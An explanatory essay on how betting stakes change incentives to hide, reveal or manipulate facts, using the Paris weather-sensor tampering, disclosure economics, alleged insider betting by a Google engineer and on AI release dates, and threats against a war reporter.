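# How benchmarks, bounties and bets change who hides and who reveals information

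## What changes when money or reputation rides on a fact

A stake is a gain or loss that depends on how a fact turns out, or on how someone measures it. What is gained or lost can be money, a reputation, a place in a ranking or freedom from a legal duty. A stake gives people who never cared about a fact a reason to care, and some of them will hide what they know, sell it, publish it, or change the fact itself. Economists have studied parts of this problem since at least the early 1970s. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, where buyers compare models by published test scores, gamblers bet on release dates, software makers pay strangers to find flaws, and some laws apply only to models above a measured threshold.

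The mechanism is easier to see in a case that has nothing to do with AI.

### A thermometer near a runway

Météo-France, the French weather service, keeps a temperature sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. For years nobody had much reason to falsify its readings, because a four-degree error lasting 15 minutes would have puzzled a few meteorologists but earned nobody anything.

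Then Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, offered daily bets on the top temperature in Paris and, according to Euronews (2026), settled them using that one sensor. On 6 April 2026 the reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes and crossed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. A second spike followed later that month, on 19 April according to Euronews and 15 April according to NPR. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an anonymous trader had bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18°C (64°F), and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. No other weather station in the area recorded the jump, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

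After Météo-France technicians inspected the station, the forecasting office complained of tampering to the airport police (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume. Tampering is strongly suspected but unconfirmed. The popular theories that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter come from online forums, and the police had confirmed neither when these reports appeared.

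The payout gave new motives to many people besides whoever may have heated the sensor with a hair dryer. A technician who sees a reading before the public does could sell it to a trader, or bet on it and keep it quiet until the bet was placed. A forecaster with an unusually good model has a reason to say nothing while buying and to speak up afterwards. The payout also gave other people a reason to check the readings. Weather enthusiasts online noticed the spike, and an analytics firm, Bubblemaps, compared the sensor with others nearby. Without the bets, probably nobody outside Météo-France would have looked.

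Polymarket has since switched to a device at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but the incentive is no smaller there.

### The terms

The Paris bet was on a forecast question, which is a question about a future or unpublished fact that comes with a rule for deciding the answer. A prediction market is an exchange for bets on such questions. It sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes how Kalshi, an American exchange, offers a range of contracts on the next day's high in a city, from "81°F or lower" to "90°F or higher". Together, the prices of these contracts form a probability distribution.

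The resolution source is the report, chart or instrument that decides a bet. In Paris it was a single sensor. In August 2026 Kalshi announced that it would settle some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company (Gil 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). An insider is someone who controls the fact or knows it before the public does.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Its test set is the questions and answers behind the reported score. If the benchmark's makers keep some of those questions from the developers whose models they score, those questions are called a held-out set. The secrecy matters because a developer who has the answers can train a model on them, and the score then overstates what the model can do.

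A bounty is a reward for whoever delivers a stated result, such as a flaw in a piece of software. The finder has to reveal the fact to collect the bounty, whereas someone who wins a bet gets paid without telling anybody what they knew.

### What an insider or a manipulator can earn

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 5 cents. An insider who knows the event will happen can buy 20,000 contracts for $1,000 and collect $20,000, a profit of $19,000.

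An insider can profit without being certain. Someone with good reason to put the chance at 50 percent, when the public puts it at 5, expects to collect 10,000 dollars from a thousand-dollar bet. Knowing that the event will not happen is worth far less, because the other side sells for 95 cents and a thousand dollars earns only about 53. The less likely the public thinks an event is, the more each dollar earns for someone who knows it is coming.

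In the extreme case of the Paris bet, the market gave the winning temperature a less than one percent chance, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, which put the takings from the two spikes at around $34,000. A $119 bet that yields $21,398 in profit implies roughly 21,500 contracts at a little over half a cent each. Buying that many is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a large order usually pushes the price up before the buyer has finished. Other traders may also guess from the rise that somebody knows something, so an insider has a reason to buy slowly and in small lots.

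A manipulator changes the outcome instead of learning it early. Let Q be the number of one-dollar contracts that the manipulator holds, and p the probability of the event if nobody interferes. The holding is then worth p × Q on average. If interference raises the probability by d, the holding is worth (p + d) × Q. The gain is the difference, and interference pays when

d × Q > cost

where the cost includes the effort, plus the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. Take 20,000 contracts and an act that lifts the probability from 5 to 55 percent. The gain is 10,000 dollars. If the act costs 500 dollars to carry out and brings a one-in-ten risk of a 50,000-dollar penalty, the total cost is 5,500 dollars and a person without scruples goes ahead. At a one-in-four risk the cost is 13,000 and the plan loses money.

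An exchange can change each part of this condition. A cap on holdings lowers Q. Settling on the median of several sensors lowers d, because warming one of them barely moves the median. Fences and police raise the cost. The formula doesn't include the importance of the fact, so a trivial number with a lot of money bet on it can be a better target than an important number with none.

This subject overlaps with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is that a measure loses its meaning once people make it a target. The law fits the manipulator who heats a sensor, because the reading no longer measures the weather. It explains little about the technician who looks at an honest reading early and bets on it. The reading is still accurate, but the technician now has a reason to keep quiet about a number he would once have told anyone who asked. Stakes can therefore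 change who has a reason to speak or keep silent even when every published figure is true.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

Publishing favourable results and withholding the rest is called selective disclosure. Arguably it shouldn't work, because an audience can infer that the missing results are unfavourable.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain why a seller who cannot lie will reveal the truth. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but not how many are inside. The seller knows the number and cannot lie on the label, but may leave it vague or blank. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label is blank, they should assume that the box is empty.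 The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so prints the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This process is usually called unravelling.

Suppose companies' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each company knows its own score, and readers value a company at the score they expect it to have. At first, readers assume that a company that hasn't published has the average score, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the rest average 0.25, so every company above 0.25 publishes too. The average then falls to 0.125 and keeps halving. After ten halvings it is below 0.001, and in the end only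 a company that scored exactly zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

If this held everywhere, a law against lying would be enough and a duty to disclose would add very little. But it holds only if publishing is free and readers can check what a company publishes, reason about what it leaves out, and know that it has a score. Milgrom was explicit about this last requirement. His buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which few real audiences can do.

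### Where the unravelling stops

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled disclosure as costly. The cost might be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the damage from letting competitors see it. Smith gives the general condition in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and the answer for evenly spread scores follows in a few steps.

Call the cost c, and suppose that companies publish only if their score is above some threshold T. A company exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing and silence, or the threshold would lie somewhere else. If it publishes, it gets T − c. If it stays silent, readers give it the average of all the silent companies, whose scores run evenly from 0 to T, and that average is T/2. So

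T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, companies publish only scores above 0.2, and readers credit every silent company with 0.1. If it costs 0.5, nobody publishes, because even a perfect score would be worth only 0.5 after the cost, and readers already credit silent companies with that much. Readers' estimates are still right on average, but they can't tell a company that scored 0.02 from one that scored 0.18.

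Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the competitive cost may fall with time. The threshold would then fall too, so mediocre results may come out late. Smith concludes that disclosure does not change what investors pay on average, because the gains of the firms that publish are offset by losses in value at the firms that don't. A firm that has not yet seen its result would therefore prefer, if it could, to commit to never publishing and avoid the cost.

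People may withhold information even when publishing it costs nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, which Smith also sets out, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

Let q be the share of companies that have no score to show. Suppose again that companies with a score publish it only above T. The silent group now has two parts:

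- companies without a score, which make up a share q of the total and whose true quality averages 1/2;
- companies with a score below T, which make up a share (1 − q)T and average T/2.

A company exactly at T must again be indifferent. Publishing gives it T, so the average of the whole silent group must also be T:

[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T] = T

Multiplying out and collecting the terms leaves T² = q(1 − T)². Taking square roots gives T = √q × (1 − T), and therefore

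T = √q / (1 + √q).

If q is 1/4, its square root is 1/2 and T is 1/3. We can check this with 120 companies. Thirty have no score, and 30 of the other 90 have scores below 1/3, so 60 stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell which of them are hiding a score. The 30 with no score would average 1/2 if they were scored, and the 30 hiding scores average 1/6, so the silent companies average 1/3 overall.

Because of the square root, a few companies with no evidence give cover to many more that have it. If just one company in a hundred has no evidence, T is about 0.09, so roughly the bottom 9 percent of the companies that do have a score can withhold it.

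Managers who stay silent in this way may still disclose their information later. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Kwon considers what happens when investors learn of bad news from another source. The managers may then speak to show that things are less bad than investors fear, which also reveals that they had the information all along.

Which model fits depends on what outsiders know. Smith suggests that costs are the likelier explanation when managers clearly have the information, and that missing evidence fits cases like drug trials, whose results arrive at times investors can't predict. An AI company's internal tests look more like drug trials, because outsiders rarely know which tests it has run.

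Milgrom described one more obstacle, the audience's limited attention. If the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the best k. The buyer knows this and discounts the report accordingly. A company that tests many private variants of a model and publishes the best score is in much the same position, except that its readers may not know N, which they need to work out the discount.

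None of these models fully describes behaviour. Managers often announce bad news voluntarily, more often than the theory can explain. Smith attributes this to the theory's assumption that managers care only about the short-term price, when they may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit.

### Who benefits from knowing early

Whether other people benefit when someone reveals information depends on what the information is good for. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971), the standard reference on this question, distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everybody will eventually learn, and Hirshleifer's example was tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, like a physical law or the millionth digit of π. Staff who know a product's release date in advance have foreknowledge,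 while someone who finds a flaw in a program has made a discovery.

In Hirshleifer's example, everyone in a community owns claims to 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad. Each good-year claim costs 0.30 units of today's corn, and each bad-year claim costs 0.50. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his 80 bad-year claims, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and uses it to buy 133 more good-year claims. He ends up with 333 units of corn instead of 200.

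Now suppose that everybody hears the news at once. Nobody will buy a bad-year claim any more, and the price of a good-year claim rises to 0.50, but each person still has 200 units because the news has produced no corn. The community should pay nothing for this information, even though it was worth a great deal to one member, because his gain came entirely from his neighbours. People may therefore spend effort on learning things a day early with no benefit to the group.

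This result holds for pure exchange, where people can trade but cannot change what they produce. If they can change it, public foreknowledge is useful to society because everyone can move investment to where it will pay. Private foreknowledge is still not useful to society, because the one person who has it does better by continuing to produce the good that will lose its value and selling it at the old price to people who don't know. Hirshleifer found that even when public foreknowledge is useful, a person gains much more from being the only one who knows than from his share of the common benefit.

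Hirshleifer also saw limits on how far anyone could exploit such knowledge. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, might have made a fortune by speculating in cotton or land. But many other things moved those prices, and nobody sold a contract on the consequences of the gin alone. Hirshleifer thought this lack of specific markets was the most important limitation. Prediction markets remove much of it. An employee who knew a launch date once had to guess how the launch would affect the share price. With a contract on the date itself, the employee doesn't have to guess. Anyone inside Google who sees its search rankings before publication can be in the same position.

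### The case that stakes bring facts into the open

But a stake can also encourage people to reveal information. In Hirshleifer's account, an informed person who has placed his bet wants the price to move, so he has good reason to tell people what he knows. In the corn example, he can put his whole wealth of 200 into good-year claims, and it rises to 333 when the news gets out. A stake also gives people a reason to look for new information. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and on this view a price is a way to collect it.

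Weather forecasting provides good evidence for this. Crosier compared the forecasts implied by five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities with the leading American and European forecasts. In six of the seven cities, the market was more accurate than the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models. Over all cities and days, the market's error after the first hour of trading was about 10 percent smaller, by a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Between its updates, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. Utilities can use this information, because one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's electricity demand, and planning for it a day ahead can save a utility tens of thousands of dollars.

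I'd expect — 

a sceptic might reply — that traders simply read every public forecast and average them. That could account for part of the lead, since the comparison is with single forecasts. It would still leave the public with a better number than it had before.

It is harder to tell how far the result applies beyond weather, which many people know a little about and nobody controls. Gil makes the same point about Kalshi's weather markets, calling them a lot harder to trade on with inside knowledge. That is fair for the weather itself, but Paris suggests that someone can tamper with the thermometer. Gil also reports that weather betting on Kalshi is on pace for $1.1 billion a year. As volumes grow, a manipulator can hold a larger Q, while the cost of warming a sensor stays the same.

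Stakes also lead people to uncover some facts that are hardly worth knowing. NPR mentions traders who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem, and others who searched the code of a musician's website for unannounced record sales. Hirshleifer compared this to a horse race that costs $100 to run and yields $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. The race is run anyway because several owners are each convinced that they will win the bets.

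The weather results are least informative about facts that only a few people in one organisation know, because there is no scattered knowledge to collect. The price can reflect such a fact only if one of those people trades on it or talks, and their employer has usually forbidden both.

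## Google search rankings and AI release dates: employees who bet on what they knew

Every December Google publishes Year in Search, a marketing list of the people and subjects that trended most in its search engine that year. An employee who saw the list early could once do little with it except spoil the surprise. In October 2025 Polymarket opened bets on who would be the most searched person of the year and who would make the top five. Google's announcement on 4 December would settle them.

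On 27 May 2026 American prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian software engineer at Google who lives in Switzerland. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he looked up the unpublished results and bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. The account's bets put $2,754,092 at risk and made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and related contracts, filed a civil complaint the same day. No trial has tested these allegations.

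### What the engineer allegedly did

The two complaints, as summarized in *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* by the law firm Morrison Foerster, allege that the engineer opened the confidential data on about 15 October and began betting the next day. He first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar for the top spot. On 27 November he allegedly looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, when traders put d4vd's chances near zero. That bet was for $381.12, according to ARY News' *Google Engineer Charged in $1.2M D4vd Insider Bet*.

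Most of the money went into bets other than the widely reported one on d4vd. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes four large bets from the complaint, each against a particular person. The last column below shows what each bet would earn at the average price paid.

| Question | Staked on "No" | Average price of "No" | Profit if "No" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
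| Bianca Censori ranks first | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV ranks first | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump ranks first | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump ranks in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

The complaint calls these figures "implied probabilities", but they must be the price of "No", because the top three would add up to 231 percent if they were chances of ranking first. Together the four bets account for $2.23 million of the $2.75 million risked and, if they all won, for roughly two thirds of the profit. Market prices implied that all four were more likely than not to win, although prosecutors describe the account's bets as being on outcomes that the market treated as unlikely. Their description does fit the betting on d4vd.

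Only one person can rank first, so somebody who knows the leader also has good reason to bet against everyone else. The bets against the Pope, Trump and Censori were still good when the lead passed from Lamar to d4vd. They also had plenty of takers. Few people may be selling a contract at a fraction of a cent, but enough people bet on the Pope to lose nearly half a million dollars to one account.

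Other traders noticed the bets, and users of Discord and X guessed that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google. The username then disappeared from the account. According to Morrison Foerster, the CFTC acknowledges in its complaint that this speculation preceded and informed the government's investigation. The FBI later traced the cryptocurrency payments. As with the Paris thermometer, the money gave strangers a reason to check something they would otherwise have ignored.

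It is less clear how many people at Google could have done the same. The internal tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner, and according to the complaint, only a limited number of employees could see the data. But Google told the Associated Press that the engineer had reached "our marketing material using a tool available to all employees" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Google also called the betting a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave.

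In the latest reported step in the case, his lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 2 September 2026. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, notes that he does not outright deny using internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, that American law does not apply to them, and that the list had no commercial value to Google.

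### Whose secret it was

American law has no general rule against trading with better information than the other side. A wheat farmer, for example, may sell futures because he has seen his own crop. The law does forbid what lawyers call misappropriation, in which an employee is given information for the employer's use and secretly uses it for himself. The law firm Debevoise explains in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) that the commodities charge is that Spagnuolo traded on material nonpublic information he obtained in breach of a duty to Google.

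Suppose a stranger on a train overhears two Google employees discussing the list and bets on it. He knows what the engineer knew and wins the same money from the same people. But he has promised Google nothing and deceived nobody, so he has breached no duty. A federal court reached this result in 1984 for Barry Switzer, an American football coach who bought a company's shares after overhearing one of its directors at an athletics meeting. It would be different if an employee had breached a duty by tipping the stranger for personal benefit, and the stranger knew it.

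So the law protects the owner of the secret. The people who bet on the Pope lose just as much to the eavesdropper as to the engineer, but under this theory they have a complaint only against the engineer.

In the other American case, prosecutors applied the duty to a soldier. In April 2026 they charged Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, with betting on the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, which he had helped to plan. He allegedly spent $33,934 and profited by about $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026, and ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) calls the trial the first for insider trading involving a prediction market.

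One of Van Dyke's lawyers has said that Van Dyke never told anybody about the raid and so kept his nondisclosure agreements. But a person can misuse a secret without disclosing it. The judge, Margaret Garnett, ruled that the defence cannot present the lawyer's argument to the jury as an answer to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

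It is less clear how much an ordinary employee must have promised. The law firm Katten notes that the Google complaints rely on the company's confidentiality policies and also describe at length how the list's secrecy created value. It is unclear whether a policy alone would have been enough.

### What the list was worth to Google

The prosecutors included that detail because they had recently lost a case on appeal. Nathaniel Chastain worked at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and bought items that he knew its homepage was about to feature. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, a crime that requires a scheme to obtain money or property. An appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025. According to *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the court reasoned that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent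 economic value to the business and its misuse causes commercial harm. The choice of homepage items was not central enough to OpenSea's business to qualify.

The complaint against Spagnuolo says that Google spends heavily on Year in Search, that the campaign's value depends partly on surprise, and that the company could lose users' attention and advertising revenue from an early leak.

The commodities charge requires the bets to be "swaps", though it does not require the list to be property. Prosecutors in the Van Dyke case quote a definition under which a swap can be a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Fisher (2026) reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that when Van Dyke's lawyers argued at an October hearing that Maduro's fall had no direct economic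 result, Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil. Sidley thinks an economic consequence is harder to argue in the Google case, because the list mainly affects Google's own revenue. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that counting such a bet as a swap would make a charity raffle a swap too.

US law also may not reach his bets, because he lives in Switzerland and used Polymarket's international platform, which bars Americans. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, compare his case with that of Phillips, a British hedge fund founder convicted of manipulating an exchange rate from abroad. An appeals court upheld that conviction in 2025, in part because an American bank had to pay $20 million as a direct result of the manipulation. The government has not alleged that anybody in the United States took the other side of the Google bets.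 Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin think its best argument is that the scheme harmed Google, an American company.

The list's value before anybody could bet on it is therefore unusually important. Prosecutors need to show that value for the property test and probably for the territorial argument, and it would also help them with the definition of a swap. Google said the list was marketing material that every employee could reach with an internal tool, which seems more useful to the defence.

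### Bets on AI releases

An AI model's release date should be an easier case for prosecutors, since rivals and customers plan around it. Polymarket takes bets on when companies will release models and on which company will lead Arena, a public leaderboard. Many people inside a company may have to know a launch date in advance, including engineers, testers, and the staff who write the announcement.

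In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on events at OpenAI. These wallets are accounts identified by a string of characters instead of a name. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Well-timed bets before the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025 also drew suspicion.

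Outsiders can make such lists because Polymarket's international platform records its trades on a public blockchain. Anybody can see when a wallet was first used to trade, and the question, stake and price of each bet. Analysts look for new wallets with large, winning bets on a single question, placed shortly before the news. An employee who opened a new account because colleagues might recognise an existing one might well leave this pattern.

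People without inside information can also have a new wallet and a single bet, for example if they opened an account because a launch was in the news. Several days before GPT-5.2 came out, The Verge reported that the model was due the following week, so anyone who read and believed the story could have placed a well-timed bet. The 13 wallets may also belong to one person, or to 13 people who read the same rumour, so they are not 13 separate pieces of evidence.

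A new wallet that wins a large bet at long odds deserves much more suspicion than one that wins by backing the favourite. Suppose 1,000 new wallets each place a large bet on a launch date, and 10 of them belong to insiders, who are always right. If the other 990 are right half the time, there are 505 winners, and only 2 percent of them are insiders. If the date was a long shot and outsiders pick it only 5 percent of the time, there are about 60 winners, and 17 percent of them are insiders. Even then, about five out of six winners have no inside information.

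An analyst who starts with the winners after a launch also misses the new wallets that bet just as heavily on the wrong date. To judge whether 13 is a lot, it would help to know how many similar wallets appeared before launches that were delayed.

The complaint against Spagnuolo has what the wallet lists lack. Google's records allegedly show when he opened the data, the blockchain shows when AlphaRaccoon bet, and the two can be put side by side. An employer has the first half of this evidence and the public has the second, which is one reason why the wallets flagged around OpenAI's launches remain unexplained. I

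​n principle OpenAI could compare its own access records with the same ledger.

A launch date also differs from a list of search results because people at the company choose it. In the terms used earlier for the manipulator, d is close to one for an executive who can move an announcement from Friday to Monday, and the executive may lose very little by doing so. There is no public evidence that anybody has moved a release to win a bet. But the suspicion would be hard to rule out, because launches often slip for ordinary reasons.

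### What a price gives away

An insider who bets also reveals information to anyone watching the price, perhaps without realizing it. Suppose a contract on a launch by Friday trades at 20 cents, and an employee who knows the date buys until the price reaches 60 cents. A rival company watching the price now has good reason to think the launch is close. It can bring its own announcement forward, cut a price, or call customers who were about to switch.

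An employee might make $10,000 on a trade that costs the company millions, but the employee considers only the $10,000 when deciding whether to trade. This mismatch is worst in small markets, because a few thousand dollars can move the price a long way.

In a betting market on military action, the enemy may be watching the price. A commander who doubles the guard whenever the odds of an attack jump will usually be wrong, but losing a night's sleep to a false alarm is much better than being unprepared for a real attack, which may be disastrous. Even a signal that is right only occasionally is therefore useful to him.

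The Van Dyke case suggests that price may not be the main way a betting market leaks information. His alleged bets cost about 7.6 cents for each dollar they eventually paid out, so he must have done most of his buying while the odds were still low, and somebody watching only the price might have missed him. But prosecutors say he opened the account on 26 December and made 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, the day before the raid on Maduro. The method that Unusual Whales used after OpenAI's launches could have been used before the raid to pick out a new account betting tens of thousands of dollars on American action in Venezuela.

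Price changes don't always reflect inside knowledge, because rumours and large gamblers move prices too. A government that knows its enemies are watching can also mislead them by placing a few bets on the wrong side. A company could do the same with its launch dates, at some legal risk. The more often people do this, the less anyone can learn from the price, which makes the market less useful to the public.

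### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who did much of the early work on prediction markets, has long argued that insiders make them better. If the purpose of a market is an accurate price, the most useful traders are the people who already know the answer, and a ban on insider trading keeps them out.

As a claim about accuracy, this is hard to dispute. On 27 November the market odds were close to zero for the man who turned out to be first, and a large bet from anyone who had seen the list would have corrected them. But the public would only have learned a celebrity's name a week early. Hirshleifer called this kind of information foreknowledge, and the $1.2 million came from other traders.

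Bets on launch dates have somewhat more practical use. An accurate price can help a business decide whether to sign a year's contract with one AI company when another is about to release something better. The same price harms the company planning the release because it reveals the secret, so better market design can't remove the leak and keep the accuracy.

Other traders pay as well, including those who never meet an insider. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1985. Take a contract on an event with an even chance, and a dealer who offers to buy or sell to anyone. Let a share m of the dealer's customers be insiders, who buy only if the event is going to happen and sell only if it is not. The rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, the chance that the next customer buys is m + (1 − m)/2, which is (1 + m)/2. If it is not, the chance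 is (1 − m)/2. The two add up to one, so after seeing a purchase the dealer should put the probability of the event at

(1 + m)/2

and must charge at least that much to avoid losing money. By the same reasoning the dealer can pay a seller only (1 − m)/2. With one insider in ten customers, the dealer sells at 55 cents and buys at 45, and an ordinary customer loses 5 cents on average on every contract. If half the customers are insiders, the prices are 75 and 25. At some point the ordinary customers leave, and then the insiders have nobody to win from and no reason to bring their information to the market. Hanson's argument works best when there are enough insiders to correct the price and too few to drive the others away.

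A defender of insiders can say that employers who want secrecy should write it into their contracts and enforce it themselves, as OpenAI did, without the exchange or the state taking part. I

In practice, employers would struggle to do this alone because the accounts are anonymous. Google's engineer allegedly traded for seven weeks, and strangers on the internet were the first to raise the alarm.

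The harm that is hardest to measure is the loss of openness inside companies. Debevoise advises firms to consider whether they restrict, log and review access to unreleased data, and its list of sensitive information includes product launches, platform rankings and cybersecurity incidents. That advice is sensible after the Google case, but if an AI company follows it fully, fewer of its staff will know when a model is due, including some who might have said that the date left too little time for testing. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and a few bad trades may not change much, but they give employers a new reason to hide release dates from their own engineers.

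Hanson's case seems strongest to me

 where the public needs a fact and the employer has no good reason to hide it, such as a dangerous defect. Even there a bet is a poor substitute for a disclosure. The insider does best by keeping quiet until he has finished buying, and the price then tells people that somebody is worried without telling them what about.

### Rules and enforcement by December 2026

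Polymarket rewrote its rules in 2026 to make clear that users may not trade on contracts where they might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome. The rule on influence covers executives who can change a launch date. Polymarket has also increased its monitoring since Van Dyke's arrest and says that it flagged his trading to the authorities. In June, according to Sidley, a leading platform announced that some users would have to verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. Such a check could stop a Google engineer from betting on Google under his own name, but it would do little to stop a friend from betting for him.

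The larger change is that federal authorities now bring cases over insider trading on prediction markets. Until April 2026 they had never charged anyone in the United States with it, and the two prosecutions since then cover both government and corporate secrets. Wire fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the Google case, the CFTC is also seeking the return of the profits and a permanent trading ban.

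It is uncertain whether the commodities charges will survive, because they depend on the definition of a swap, which the exchanges and several states are disputing. The states want to regulate prediction markets as gambling, while the exchanges say their contracts are federally regulated derivatives. The Trump administration has sued states in support of the exchanges. Law360 reports in *Mich. Judge Opens Door For Prediction Market Enforcement* that a federal judge in Michigan saw little difference between sports contracts and conventional sports betting. In the Van Dyke case, prosecutors have had to argue that bets on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic" and count as swaps regardless of what two appeals courts have said, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*.

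Garnett refused to dismiss the charges and left the question of whether these bets are swaps for the trial, where the answer could decide three of the five counts. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation quoted by Wired, expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court. If the courts decide that the bets are not swaps, the exchanges will lose their main defence against state gambling law, and employees who bet on their employer's secrets will no longer face the commodities charge. Prosecutors could still charge them with wire fraud, but would have to show that the secret was worth something to the employer.

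## A missile report and a Spotify chart: pressure on the sources that settle bets

The Google engineer allegedly made $1.2 million without changing any names on the list. Bettors with no inside knowledge can still improve their odds by influencing the source that settles the bet. In March 2026, several bettors tried to influence a war reporter. In June, somebody faked enough plays of a pop song to push it to the top of a Spotify chart used to settle bets.

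### A missile near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, wrote on the paper's live blog that the missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. He relied on the rescue services' account and a video of the explosion. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened next.

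Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. Bettors therefore cared a great deal whether a whole warhead had landed or only debris from an intercepted missile, though hardly anyone else did because the blast had hurt nobody.

That same day a man calling himself Aviv emailed Fabian that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. Fabian replied that, from what he knew from the army, it was a warhead, and that fragments don't normally explode like hundreds of kilograms of explosives. A "Daniel" asked on Wednesday for a correction that night, and on Thursday for one that morning. Then someone circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to tell Daniel that the army had confirmed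 an interception and that a correction was on its way. A forgery like this could sway other bettors even if Fabian never changed his report.

A journalist at another outlet also asked Fabian to change the report, as a favour to an acquaintance. After Fabian explained why someone might want this, the journalist confronted the acquaintance. The acquaintance admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian.

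The threats began just after midnight on Sunday 15 March. Someone calling himself "Haim" wrote on WhatsApp that if Fabian made Haim's group lose $900,000, the group would spend at least that much to "finish" him. He gave details about Fabian's parents and siblings, set one deadline after another, and offered money if Fabian gave in. Fabian went to the police and published a full account on Monday. According to CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it*, the threats then stopped, and Fabian says the police know who sent them.

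Fabian told CTech that he never considered changing the article. But in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), he says he wondered whether to give in, because the detail hardly mattered. He decided that the bettors would come back for other changes once they knew they could make money this way.

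Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts of "all involved" and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer The Times of Israel's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or prevent such pressure in future.

### Most of the money came after the report

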